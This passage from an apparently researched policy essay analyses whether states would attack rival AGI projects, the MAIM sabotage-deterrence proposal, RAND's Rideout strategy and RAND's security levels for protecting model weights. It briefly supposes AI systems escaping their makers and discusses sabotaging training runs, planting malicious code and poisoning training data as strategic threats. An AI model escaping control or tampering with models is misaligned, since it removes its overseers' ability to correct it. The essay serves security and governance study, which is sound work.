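Katzke and Futerman make the most detailed case that a rival would strike. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, as advocates of racing to build it believe. A rival would then expect to lose the nuclear deterrent that keeps it safe. An all-out attack on the United States would be no better, since it would bring nuclear retaliation. But the rival might judge that it could keep an attack limited by using cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. American nuclear retaliation would then be uncertain, because both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange, and the rival might prefer that risk to certain subjugation. Katzke and Futerman add that the option of a non-nuclear attack might make a strike more likely.

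This argument is a strong reply to people who want to race, because it uses only their own assumptions, but it is weaker as a prediction. The rival needs an attack small enough that the United States would not escalate, yet large enough to remove the American lead. Mueller thinks that physically crippling America's large and scattered AI industry would take far more than a few strikes with low casualties. If he is right, any attack large enough to work would also be large enough to make the United States escalate. The argument is more worrying if the leading project depends on one or two enormous sites that nobody could replace quickly.

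Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose a race but are more doubtful that a rival would attack. They argue that superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and that policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They also think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Bombing data centres might, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and the authors find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless from outside.

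The argument that officials see advanced AI as science fiction has become weaker. In 2026 the head of China's Ministry of State Security publicly named American models as a threat to critical infrastructure. Seeing the models as a threat is still far from believing in an intelligence explosion, but officials who hold this view no longer regard advanced AI as fantasy.

Rendall and colleagues also describe when their doubts would not hold. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and either government might do so again rather than let the other gain a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if one government saw that the other's leading AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims. An AI race could turn a crisis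 there into a war that neither side would have started over AI alone.

In his chapter in the RAND and Perry World House collection, Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more. A country with a secure nuclear force could therefore fall far behind in AI and still refuse demands that threatened its survival, and the loss, L, would be much smaller than a country fearing total defeat would assume. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

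He also argues that if AGI makes it easier to hack military systems, commanders on both sides will be less sure that their own complex operations will work. That would lower s for everybody, and he thinks it could make war slightly less likely, provided both sides have similar capabilities.

Burdette and Demelash base their low estimate of the risk of preventive war on a list of political conditions that encourage such wars, which they apply to three scenarios. The test may explain why they think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works, so it has a firmer idea of what a rival's AGI could do to it. Its own AGI might help it plan and carry out the attack (raising s) and blunt the response (lowering C). With s = 0.6 and C = 10, such a state would gain by attacking even if it saw only a 17% chance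 of ruin. It should be most tempted to attack when it expects the rival to catch up soon.

Beliefs matter a great deal in all of these accounts. In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) concludes from the RAND research that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. He doesn't conclude that anyone should withhold this information from them. But a campaign to make governments take AGI seriously raises π unless it also gives them some reason to think they would survive AGI.

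Uncertainty about what AGI will do can also either encourage or discourage an attack. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, it might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is. In the test, uncertainty about π raises the value of waiting for better information, as long as the rival believes it will still be able to act later. If the rival thinks the opportunity is closing, it will treat the same uncertainty as a reason to hurry.

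Both sides face some of the same dangers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. A builder that shares its rival's fear of losing control has its own reason to slow down, unlike one bent on domination.

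Simulation games give a more pessimistic picture than RAND's estimates. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one in which teams play the leading actors in an AI race, including governments such as those of China and the United States. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers say that this concern has grown over the years. Players learn from the game that the stakes are high, and nobody dies when they order a strike. The results are therefore better evidence that intelligent people can decide to attack than of how often governments would.

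### What states did about nuclear programmes

No state is known to have attacked another to stop it from building AGI, so the closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps analysed the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. They found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two states had fought each other before, when the state building the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

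These findings suggest that the risk of attack depends on hostility between the two governments as well as on the technology, so the same AGI project would be safer in a country with few enemies. They also suggest that the United States is more likely to attack a Chinese project than China is to attack an American one, because China is more autocratic. But attacks on nuclear facilities are rare, and many took place in wars that had started for other reasons, such as the Allied raids on the heavy water plant at Vemork in Norway during the Second World War and Iraq's bombing of Iran's Bushehr reactor in the 1980s.

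**China, 1963–64.** In the case most like a race between great powers, nobody attacked. Officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson studied ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including air strikes and sabotage. In 1963 the American envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a Chinese bomb would not much change the balance of power and that a strike would probably only delay it. In September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a weapon than attack it unprovoked, and China tested one the following month.

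In the test's terms, American officials thought that π and s were low and that C was high. The United States held back even though China was poor, had a small nuclear programme and had no bomb with which to retaliate. Soviet leaders also considered striking China's nuclear sites during the 1969 border conflict, when China had a few weapons, but did not. This is encouraging for AGI, but American officials could tell themselves that the United States would still be far stronger than a China with the bomb. They could not say the same about an AGI that they expected to give its holder a decisive advantage.

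**Osirak, 1981.** Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it went into operation. The Israeli government saw a closing opportunity of the kind described above, partly because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material. The raid destroyed its target and did Israel little harm. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argued that it led Saddam Hussein to start a covert and far more determined weapons programme. A strike can therefore raise the danger it was meant to reduce, which the simple test leaves out. An institution that survived an attack on its AGI project would probably become more secretive, more hostile and better funded by its government.

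Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 machines. Iran replaced them, and estimates of the delay range from negligible to a year or two. Nobody went to war over it. Stuxnet is the best example of an attack with a low s and a very low C, and a similar attack seems the most likely kind against an AI project.

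Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025 and killed several of the country's leading nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a site at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within days. American military intelligence estimated in a leaked early assessment that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. International inspectors could not verify afterwards where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were in armed conflict again.

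Fordow is a good test of the argument about unfinished hardening. Iran built the plant deep inside a mountain. In 2011 and 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity", in which Israel could no longer stop it by force, and urged a decision before then. Hardening created strong pressure for an early strike, but Israel did not attack at that time. When the attack came in 2025, the United States had bombs heavy enough to threaten Fordow, so hardening had narrowed the list of possible attackers to one country but had not made the plant safe. An AGI project that put its computers underground might end up in a similar position.

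These cases support Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for war between the United States and China. States struck when they expected to get away with it, and mostly against countries that could not hit back hard. But nuclear weapons do not always prevent an attack. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, although Israel was widely believed to have a nuclear arsenal. The record is less reassuring for a smaller country or an international body that held AGI without nuclear weapons of its own, because C would be lower for an attacker.

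The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is hard to apply directly to AI for two reasons. First, an attack on AI is less effective, because a bomb programme needs rare material that an attacker can bury or scatter, whereas a developer can copy a trained model to another building in hours. Second, a delay may be worth more in an AI race. Delaying Iraq or Iran by a year did not make Israel stronger in any lasting way, but delaying the leading AI company by a year could let the attacker reach AGI first.

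### Strikes on data centres

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack shows that a government already at war may treat commercial data centres as military targets. But Iran was not trying to stop AGI, so the attack is weak evidence about whether a state would start a war for that purpose.

Iran's attack also shows a way around the threat of retaliation, because it hit an American company without hitting American soil. Any president would be under enormous pressure to respond to an attack on a building in Virginia, but probably less if the same computers were in a third country. An institution that spreads its work over several countries to survive an attack (lowering s) may therefore also make each site less risky to attack (lowering C).

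American analysts have begun to openly discuss striking Chinese data centres. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges the US government to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes argues that in some circumstances Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before the system exists. Officials would have to work out which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

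CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. For most rivals, theft will be the better option because it costs less than a strike and is less likely to start a war. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its holder would have to find effective uses that were worth their cost. The longer that takes, the more time a rival has to copy the system before facing ruin, and the weaker its reason to attack.

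His competition has four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one alone has it, and both have it. The temptation to strike should be strongest in the middle two phases, for the country that is behind and, if Burdette and Demelash are right, for the one ahead as well. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI does not arrive at a single visible moment. Leaders who had planned to strike only when a rival was on the cusp would then have no clear signal to act on, and might fail to notice that the rival had reached that point or wrongly believe that it had.

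## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack, which makes an AGI race dangerous, to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if every government expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, no government will make one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could start a nuclear war and expect to survive it.

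### Why its authors call it the default

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will end up in MAIM without a formal agreement, because they will have both a reason to sabotage a leading project and the means to do it. They will have that reason whether the project's owner keeps or loses control of a superintelligence.

On the means of sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily. They describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and the supply chains for the best chips as so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Intelligence services and military hackers also need little encouragement, since their job is already to spy on rivals' computers and prepare to disrupt them.

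The threats form a ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts on a low rung gives its rival a chance to back down and finds out whether a mild measure is enough. IAPS extends the ladder to nuclear weapons, but thinks China is much less likely to use the higher rungs than the lower ones.

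The authors don't expect the standoff to remain stable without effort. They recommend that

- governments tell each other which AI projects they would find intolerable, and how they would respond
- each side stay able to observe and disrupt the other's projects, and avoid hardening its own in ways that look like a drastic escalation
- companies build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people
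- states learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services
- inspections, some of them with the help of AI, eventually supplement spying.

IAPS separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation that governments should support it. It breaks the prediction down into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

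1. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China then acts to prevent this, and delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Together, these premises give about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI by six months or more. The premises affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Whether the standoff would then last for years or one side would attempt a secret breakout is a further question, which IAPS treats separately.

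If MAIM is the default, it is odd that governments do not already threaten each other's AI projects. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises this puzzle. The essay gives his views rather than the institute's. Perhaps nobody has come close enough to superintelligence, or perhaps governments don't think in terms of MAIM. China's reaction to Mythos Preview in 2026 fits either explanation, since officials called such models dangerous but are not known to have threatened sabotage.

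### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM lacks most of them. (Delaney also wrote the IAPS analysis.) The table also includes the difference in timing.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A state responds after a blow | A state acts before the capability exists |
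| Red line | A nuclear attack | A project that might lead to dominance |
| Warning | States can see missiles coming | States see buildings and guess at capabilities |
| Source of an attack | Usually clear | Often hard to trace |
| Ability to respond | Survives a first strike | Unknown, and a lead in AI might remove it |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | Possibly only a delay |
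| Control | Weapons do nothing until people launch them | An AI system might escape its makers |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know how it works | Few governments have thought about it |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these differences don't matter. MAIM doesn't need a force that can retaliate after an attack, because states disrupt a project before it can hurt them. It also doesn't need anyone to trace the sabotage, since a builder who expects sabotage may hold back no matter who is likely to carry it out. They add that nuclear deterrence has worked even though events often strained its assumptions, and that MAIM only has to last some years, until states can move to a verified arrangement.

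The argument that sabotage is hard to trace fits badly with the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, mild sabotage to warn a builder that it has gone too far. But a builder that mistakes a spoiled training run for a software fault, or blames the wrong country, will learn nothing from the warning.

MAIM also gives leaders less reason to wait. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that it inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike. A leader who wasn't sure whether an attack was real could wait to find out. Under MAIM, a leader who waits may lose the chance to act, because a rival that reaches superintelligence first could block the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison isn't very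 reassuring, because those efforts led to the bombing of Iran even though it had no nuclear weapons.

For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to keep the peace, rivals must detect a dangerous project in time, be able to stop it, know roughly what would provoke the other side, and keep any conflict small. Companies must also secure their systems well enough to keep criminals out, but not so well that rival states can't get in.

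### Seeing a dangerous project in time

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two kinds of mistake a state can make when it watches a rival. It may see China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China is racing to superintelligence. Or it may watch the chips and miss a new algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost much less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

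Arnold adds that a state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false reports that it is behind. Spies who can measure a project's progress may also be able to steal its secrets, so a government could mistake the surveillance that MAIM requires for an attempt to win the race. He worries most about a spiral in which each side thinks the other is about to attack and tries to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but misjudging a rival does more harm when a government's doctrine is to act on what it sees. Their better reply is that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise holds that governments could make the standoff more stable by increasing visibility and the ability to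 sabotage.

MIRI's essay objects that using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections is circular. A government can't credibly threaten to attack when its rival crosses a line unless it can see the rival cross it, which would require the inspections. It could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as every data centre above a certain size, until the rival agreed to inspections. But many of those data centres would be doing nothing dangerous, and Abecassis expects states to resist such threats as blackmail.

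### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis is sceptical about milder methods too. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and restore an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips also come in several types and have several owners, who can switch them off when they notice an attack.

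In the simulation games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other covertly, and both continue developing AI more slowly. He has not yet seen espionage, cyberwar or even physical strikes halt development in a game, though he admits that the sample is small.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined builder, because it can make the builder spend research money on protection and push it towards less alarming methods. IAPS adds that a saboteur might not have to destroy anything. If China could plausibly claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model, the United States might hesitate to use that model for military work.

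Rehman and colleagues argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by stopping its own AI programme as by having a rival sabotage it, because the programme is lost either way. On that view, the state may as well continue despite the threat. This objection would hold even if sabotage usually worked.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let m be the chance that sabotage ruins a project, G the gain if the project succeeds, and D the damage the builder suffers from sabotage on top of losing the project. Count stopping as zero. A builder who carries on expects

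(1 − m) × G − m × D

so the threat deters it only if m × D > (1 − m) × G. If D is zero, even a 99% chance of failure isn't enough. With G = 100, the damage has to exceed 100 when sabotage works half the time, 25 when it works 80% of the time, and about 5 when it works 95% of the time.

There are two ways to make D large. One is to punish the builder by attacking things unrelated to the project. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to do this, and that it would be much more dangerous than only trying to make the project fail. The other is to draw a narrower red line. If it forbids only fully automated AI research, a builder can keep its profitable AI industry by respecting the line and would put that industry at risk by crossing it. Rehman and colleagues' objection is therefore strong against a demand to stop all AI development, but weaker against a narrow red line. However, crossing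 the line endangers the rest of the industry only if an attack would also damage computers that do ordinary work.

Risk-averse leaders might give up at a lower level of danger than the formula suggests. Abecassis accepts this but notes that they might equally take unusual risks if they thought a rival was about to dominate them.

### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose treating an "intelligence recursion" as a red line, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out without people, as opposed to research in which people use AI. In their example, thousands of AIs design the next generation of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be far too vague as a threshold.

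Abecassis thinks this red line comes too late, because a state would have to notice the recursion, confirm it, decide what to do and act. If that took four months, the state would have eight months to spare if the recursion took a year, but would act too late if it took three months. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that inspections could make earlier red lines possible.

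A builder could also approach the line in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. Suppose AI does a share f of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast if AI does half the work, 10 times at 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. In this example, a company could double its speed by moving from 90% to 95% automation, and a foreign intelligence service might not notice, which makes the line hard to police. The real gains would be smaller because experiments take time whoever designs them.

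Defenders of MAIM answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals have not tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. IAPS gives the example of Russian pilots flying near NATO countries, who don't know exactly what would get them shot down but are still more careful than they would be if nobody ever fired.

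These examples support ambiguity about how large a provocation has to be, but they are less helpful when the other side may not see the provocation at all. A power grid failure or a jet crossing a border is easy to notice, whereas a company can automate its research inside an existing building. Talks between governments could reduce the ambiguity, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but only if they also produced a way to check what was happening inside such buildings.

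Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at something outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Governments could monitor and enforce such a line much more easily, but they would be preventing advanced AI altogether, and giving up many of its benefits for a time, instead of stopping one dangerous use of it.

### Keeping the fight small

A state that expects retaliation may never attempt sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that, under its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of such a strike. MAIM would then fail because nobody would try to stop the leading project.

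The two sides would also disagree about who started the fight. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is coercive and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. They expect international norms to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do. Until then, most governments will see a training run as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war, so the victim will probably respond as it would to any act of war.

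Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres suggest that a physical attack would be hard to contain, because striking a commercial data centre can harm people who have nothing to do with AI and the list of targets can grow quickly. Kahn (2026) reported that the strikes in March forced three sites offline and disrupted banking and payments. By the end of that month, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, Iranian state media were threatening a list of American companies that included Apple, Intel and Nvidia.

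Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the escalation ladder to give both sides time to negotiate. IAPS thinks the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China, if worried enough to attack, would probably also agree to slow its own AI development. If so, both governments would have a settlement to aim for, though hawks in Washington might call it surrender to blackmail.

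Leaders who took the threat seriously might also escalate faster than MAIM recommends. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures would help keep a crisis slow.

An attack large enough to stop an AGI project would probably escalate, so Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) looks most workable when briefly delaying the project would be enough.

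The standoff also has to deter more than two countries. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Such a state has little AI of its own to lose, so threatening to sabotage its projects would not restrain it.

### Secure against criminals, open to rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for companies to guard their models well enough to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. Under MAIM, however, rival states must still be able to observe and disrupt those models. IAPS concludes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not pursue the highest level of security, which is meant to keep out the most capable states.

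Governments seem unlikely to accept being vulnerable to sabotage for long. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. The United States would commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, and combine a detailed classified policy with a short, less specific public one. If the strategy worked, it would remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

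*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja fear the same outcome and want states to preserve each other's access. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that states might agree to keep their computing power centralised even when they no longer need to. The commenter also counts theft as sabotage, because copying a rival's model narrows the gap between states.

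A company could guard the model weights extremely well but leave the building above ground, in a known place, with an exposed power supply. Rivals could then stop the project without being able to copy it. But they would have to attack the building to do so, which is a much greater escalation than a cyberattack.

The gap between what criminals and states can do may also shrink. If models such as Mythos Preview make skilled hacking widely available, a company that leaves itself open to the Chinese government will eventually be open to gangs as well. Staying vulnerable to states but not to criminals looks like the hardest of MAIM's five conditions to meet for long. It also conflicts directly with institutional readiness, because a company with weak security could hardly claim to be fit to hold AGI, even if the weakness made war less likely.

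### Riding out a rival's AGI

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy offers a different way to keep the peace: it would prepare the United States to withstand another country's AGI. Frelinger and Mueller want to keep as many options open as possible for a world with advanced AI, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They drew on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

MAIM deters countries from racing by keeping their projects vulnerable, while Rideout removes the need to attack by making countries hard to ruin. The simple test for an attack is s × π × L > C. If a strike has a 40% chance of working (s) and a cost of 20 (C), a rival certain of ruin (π = 1) gains by attacking whenever its loss (L) is above 50. If it could prepare well enough to bring that loss below 50, it would have no reason to attack, however sure it was that the other side would reach AGI first. It also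 wouldn't need to know when that would happen, so Rideout depends much less than MAIM on good intelligence and red lines.

In July 2026 RAND analysts argued that resilience to damaging AI incidents may also give a country a strategic advantage if such incidents become common. Money spent on it would therefore not be wasted if AGI came late or gave its holder less power than people fear. Mazarr makes resilience central to his alternative to MAIM, in which countries would also pledge not to attack each other's AI.

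Hendrycks and Khoja would object that nobody can ride out a superintelligence that makes nuclear deterrence useless. They also expect a secretive and heavily hardened race to cause panic. Rideout assumes that AGI will arrive gradually and unevenly, or at least that its holder could not disarm a prepared nuclear power. It also offers little protection against accidents, because it does nothing to stop another country from building a superintelligence that escapes its makers. A country that could withstand a foreign army with better weapons might not survive such an escape.

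On present evidence, Rideout seems the safer policy for a country with nuclear weapons. Most of its measures are useful whatever AGI turns out to be, and under it a mistake about a rival's progress would not start a war. The case for MAIM would be stronger if governments saw a fast intelligence explosion coming and had good grounds to think nobody could control it. A country can't fully adopt both, since each step that makes its AI industry harder to disrupt also makes MAIM's threat against it less credible.

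### Signs that a standoff is about to fail

An observer can't measure how deterred a government is, but can watch for changes that would make waiting look more dangerous to one side.

| What to watch | Stable standoff | Standoff about to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Governments keep discussing which projects alarm them | One side breaks off talks or ends inspections |
| Sites | Large data centres stay in known places | A project rushes underground or moves its computing out of sight |
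| The lead | Small, and rivals can still catch up | The leader automates its research while rivals lose the ability to copy it |
| Sabotage | Rare and mild, with a pause or talks afterwards | More frequent or physical, while the project carries on |
| Authority to attack | Senior leaders decide, and take their time | Commanders get advance permission, or prepare automatic responses |
| Targets under threat | AI projects only | Power grids, banks or nuclear forces as well |

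Some of these signs are ambiguous. A company may move its computers underground only to protect them from Iranian drones. Several changes at once should worry an observer much more than any one of them, especially if a project becomes both faster and harder to see. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In those conditions, each government would have to assume the worst and decide quickly.

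The absence of sabotage is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that both sides are holding back or that one has hidden its project so well that the other cannot find it to attack. The best evidence of deterrence would be a builder that could automate its research but chose not to, and let its rival verify this.

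## Securing the model and the site

Leading AI developers can probably stop most criminals from stealing their models, but none has shown that it could stop a state that made the theft a top priority. MAIM depends on developers remaining somewhat vulnerable to states, but an institution that can't prevent the theft of its AGI isn't ready to have one. Yudkowsky's criteria for an AGI project also include security.

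### RAND's five security levels

Most writers on the subject use the security scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and lists 38 ways to steal model weights. It defines each security level by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* summarises the budgets and team sizes that RAND assumes for state attackers.

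| Level | Attacker | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
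| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services, with about 100 people and up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, encryption that works while chips use the weights, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

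Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it. RAND wants so many layers because each one lowers an attacker's chance of getting through them all. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through any one layer, it would have a 25% chance of getting through two, about a 6% chance of getting through four, and a 0.4% chance of getting through eight. The odds fall this quickly only if the layers fail independently. If one employee could open all eight, an attacker would only need to bribe that employee.

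A company that stops most attacks may still lose its model's weights, because the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. If a company faced ten of these operations and its defences stopped 95% of such attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 40%.

Model weights are easier to protect than most secrets because they are so large. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so a hardware limit on the speed of outgoing data gives a company time to notice a theft. At 1 megabyte a second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

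Limiting how fast data can leave the site can't protect a research idea that fits on one page. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a thief can learn some methods from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, and proposes a separate five-level scale for them. Better methods can greatly reduce the computing power a project needs, as they did for GPT-5, so a rival with large data centres might gain almost as much from stealing methods as from stealing weights.

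RAND's 2024 scale also covers only theft. It leaves out sabotage, whether by tampering with a model or by preventing it from running, so a company could reach SL5 and still lose its power supply to a missile strike.

### Why a company can't reach SL5 alone

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that fully achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. One obstacle is that a company selling access to a model has to keep it online, and RAND doubted that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products. RAND wanted engineers to develop tamper-resistant devices that could run a model without releasing its weights.

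Governments also know about attack methods that companies don't. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company's security team therefore has to defend against methods that it may never have heard of and that its own country's intelligence service may have used. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says companies may need help from intelligence agencies at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5.

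Nobody has publicly tested how much protection SL5 would give. RAND defines it only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Because the experts disagree so widely, an institution that met every SL5 requirement would still not know how safe its weights were.

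The most detailed plan so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data centre operators and security specialists. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published its first draft in March 2026. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare:

- The company's most sensitive work would run on a network with no connection to the outside world.
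- Machines that can read the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", and each enclave would occupy a single facility.
- A physical limit on outgoing data would make it impractical to copy the weights even if other defences failed.
- Staff would need two people present in the most sensitive areas, and the company would watch those with the most access intensively.

Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that current AI chips don't meet the draft's requirements, and that chip makers need years to add security features. Companies also have no reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. Thiergart and colleagues call their staff vetting system the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but they don't know whether it would be strong enough.

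In May 2025 the task force's co-leader said in *Security* that the task force wanted American AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years (Thiergart 2025). The 2026 draft aims for companies to have that option in 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Members of the team behind RAND's scale go further and propose a national sprint to reach SL5 in an essay published by IFP.

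A small group of people has written most of this work. Dan Lahav co-wrote both RAND's 2024 report and *AI Security Priorities*, which ranks partnerships between government and AI companies among the ten most important needs. He also co-founded Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers. The case for state help seems sound, but these publications are not independent confirmations of it.

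### Where developers stand

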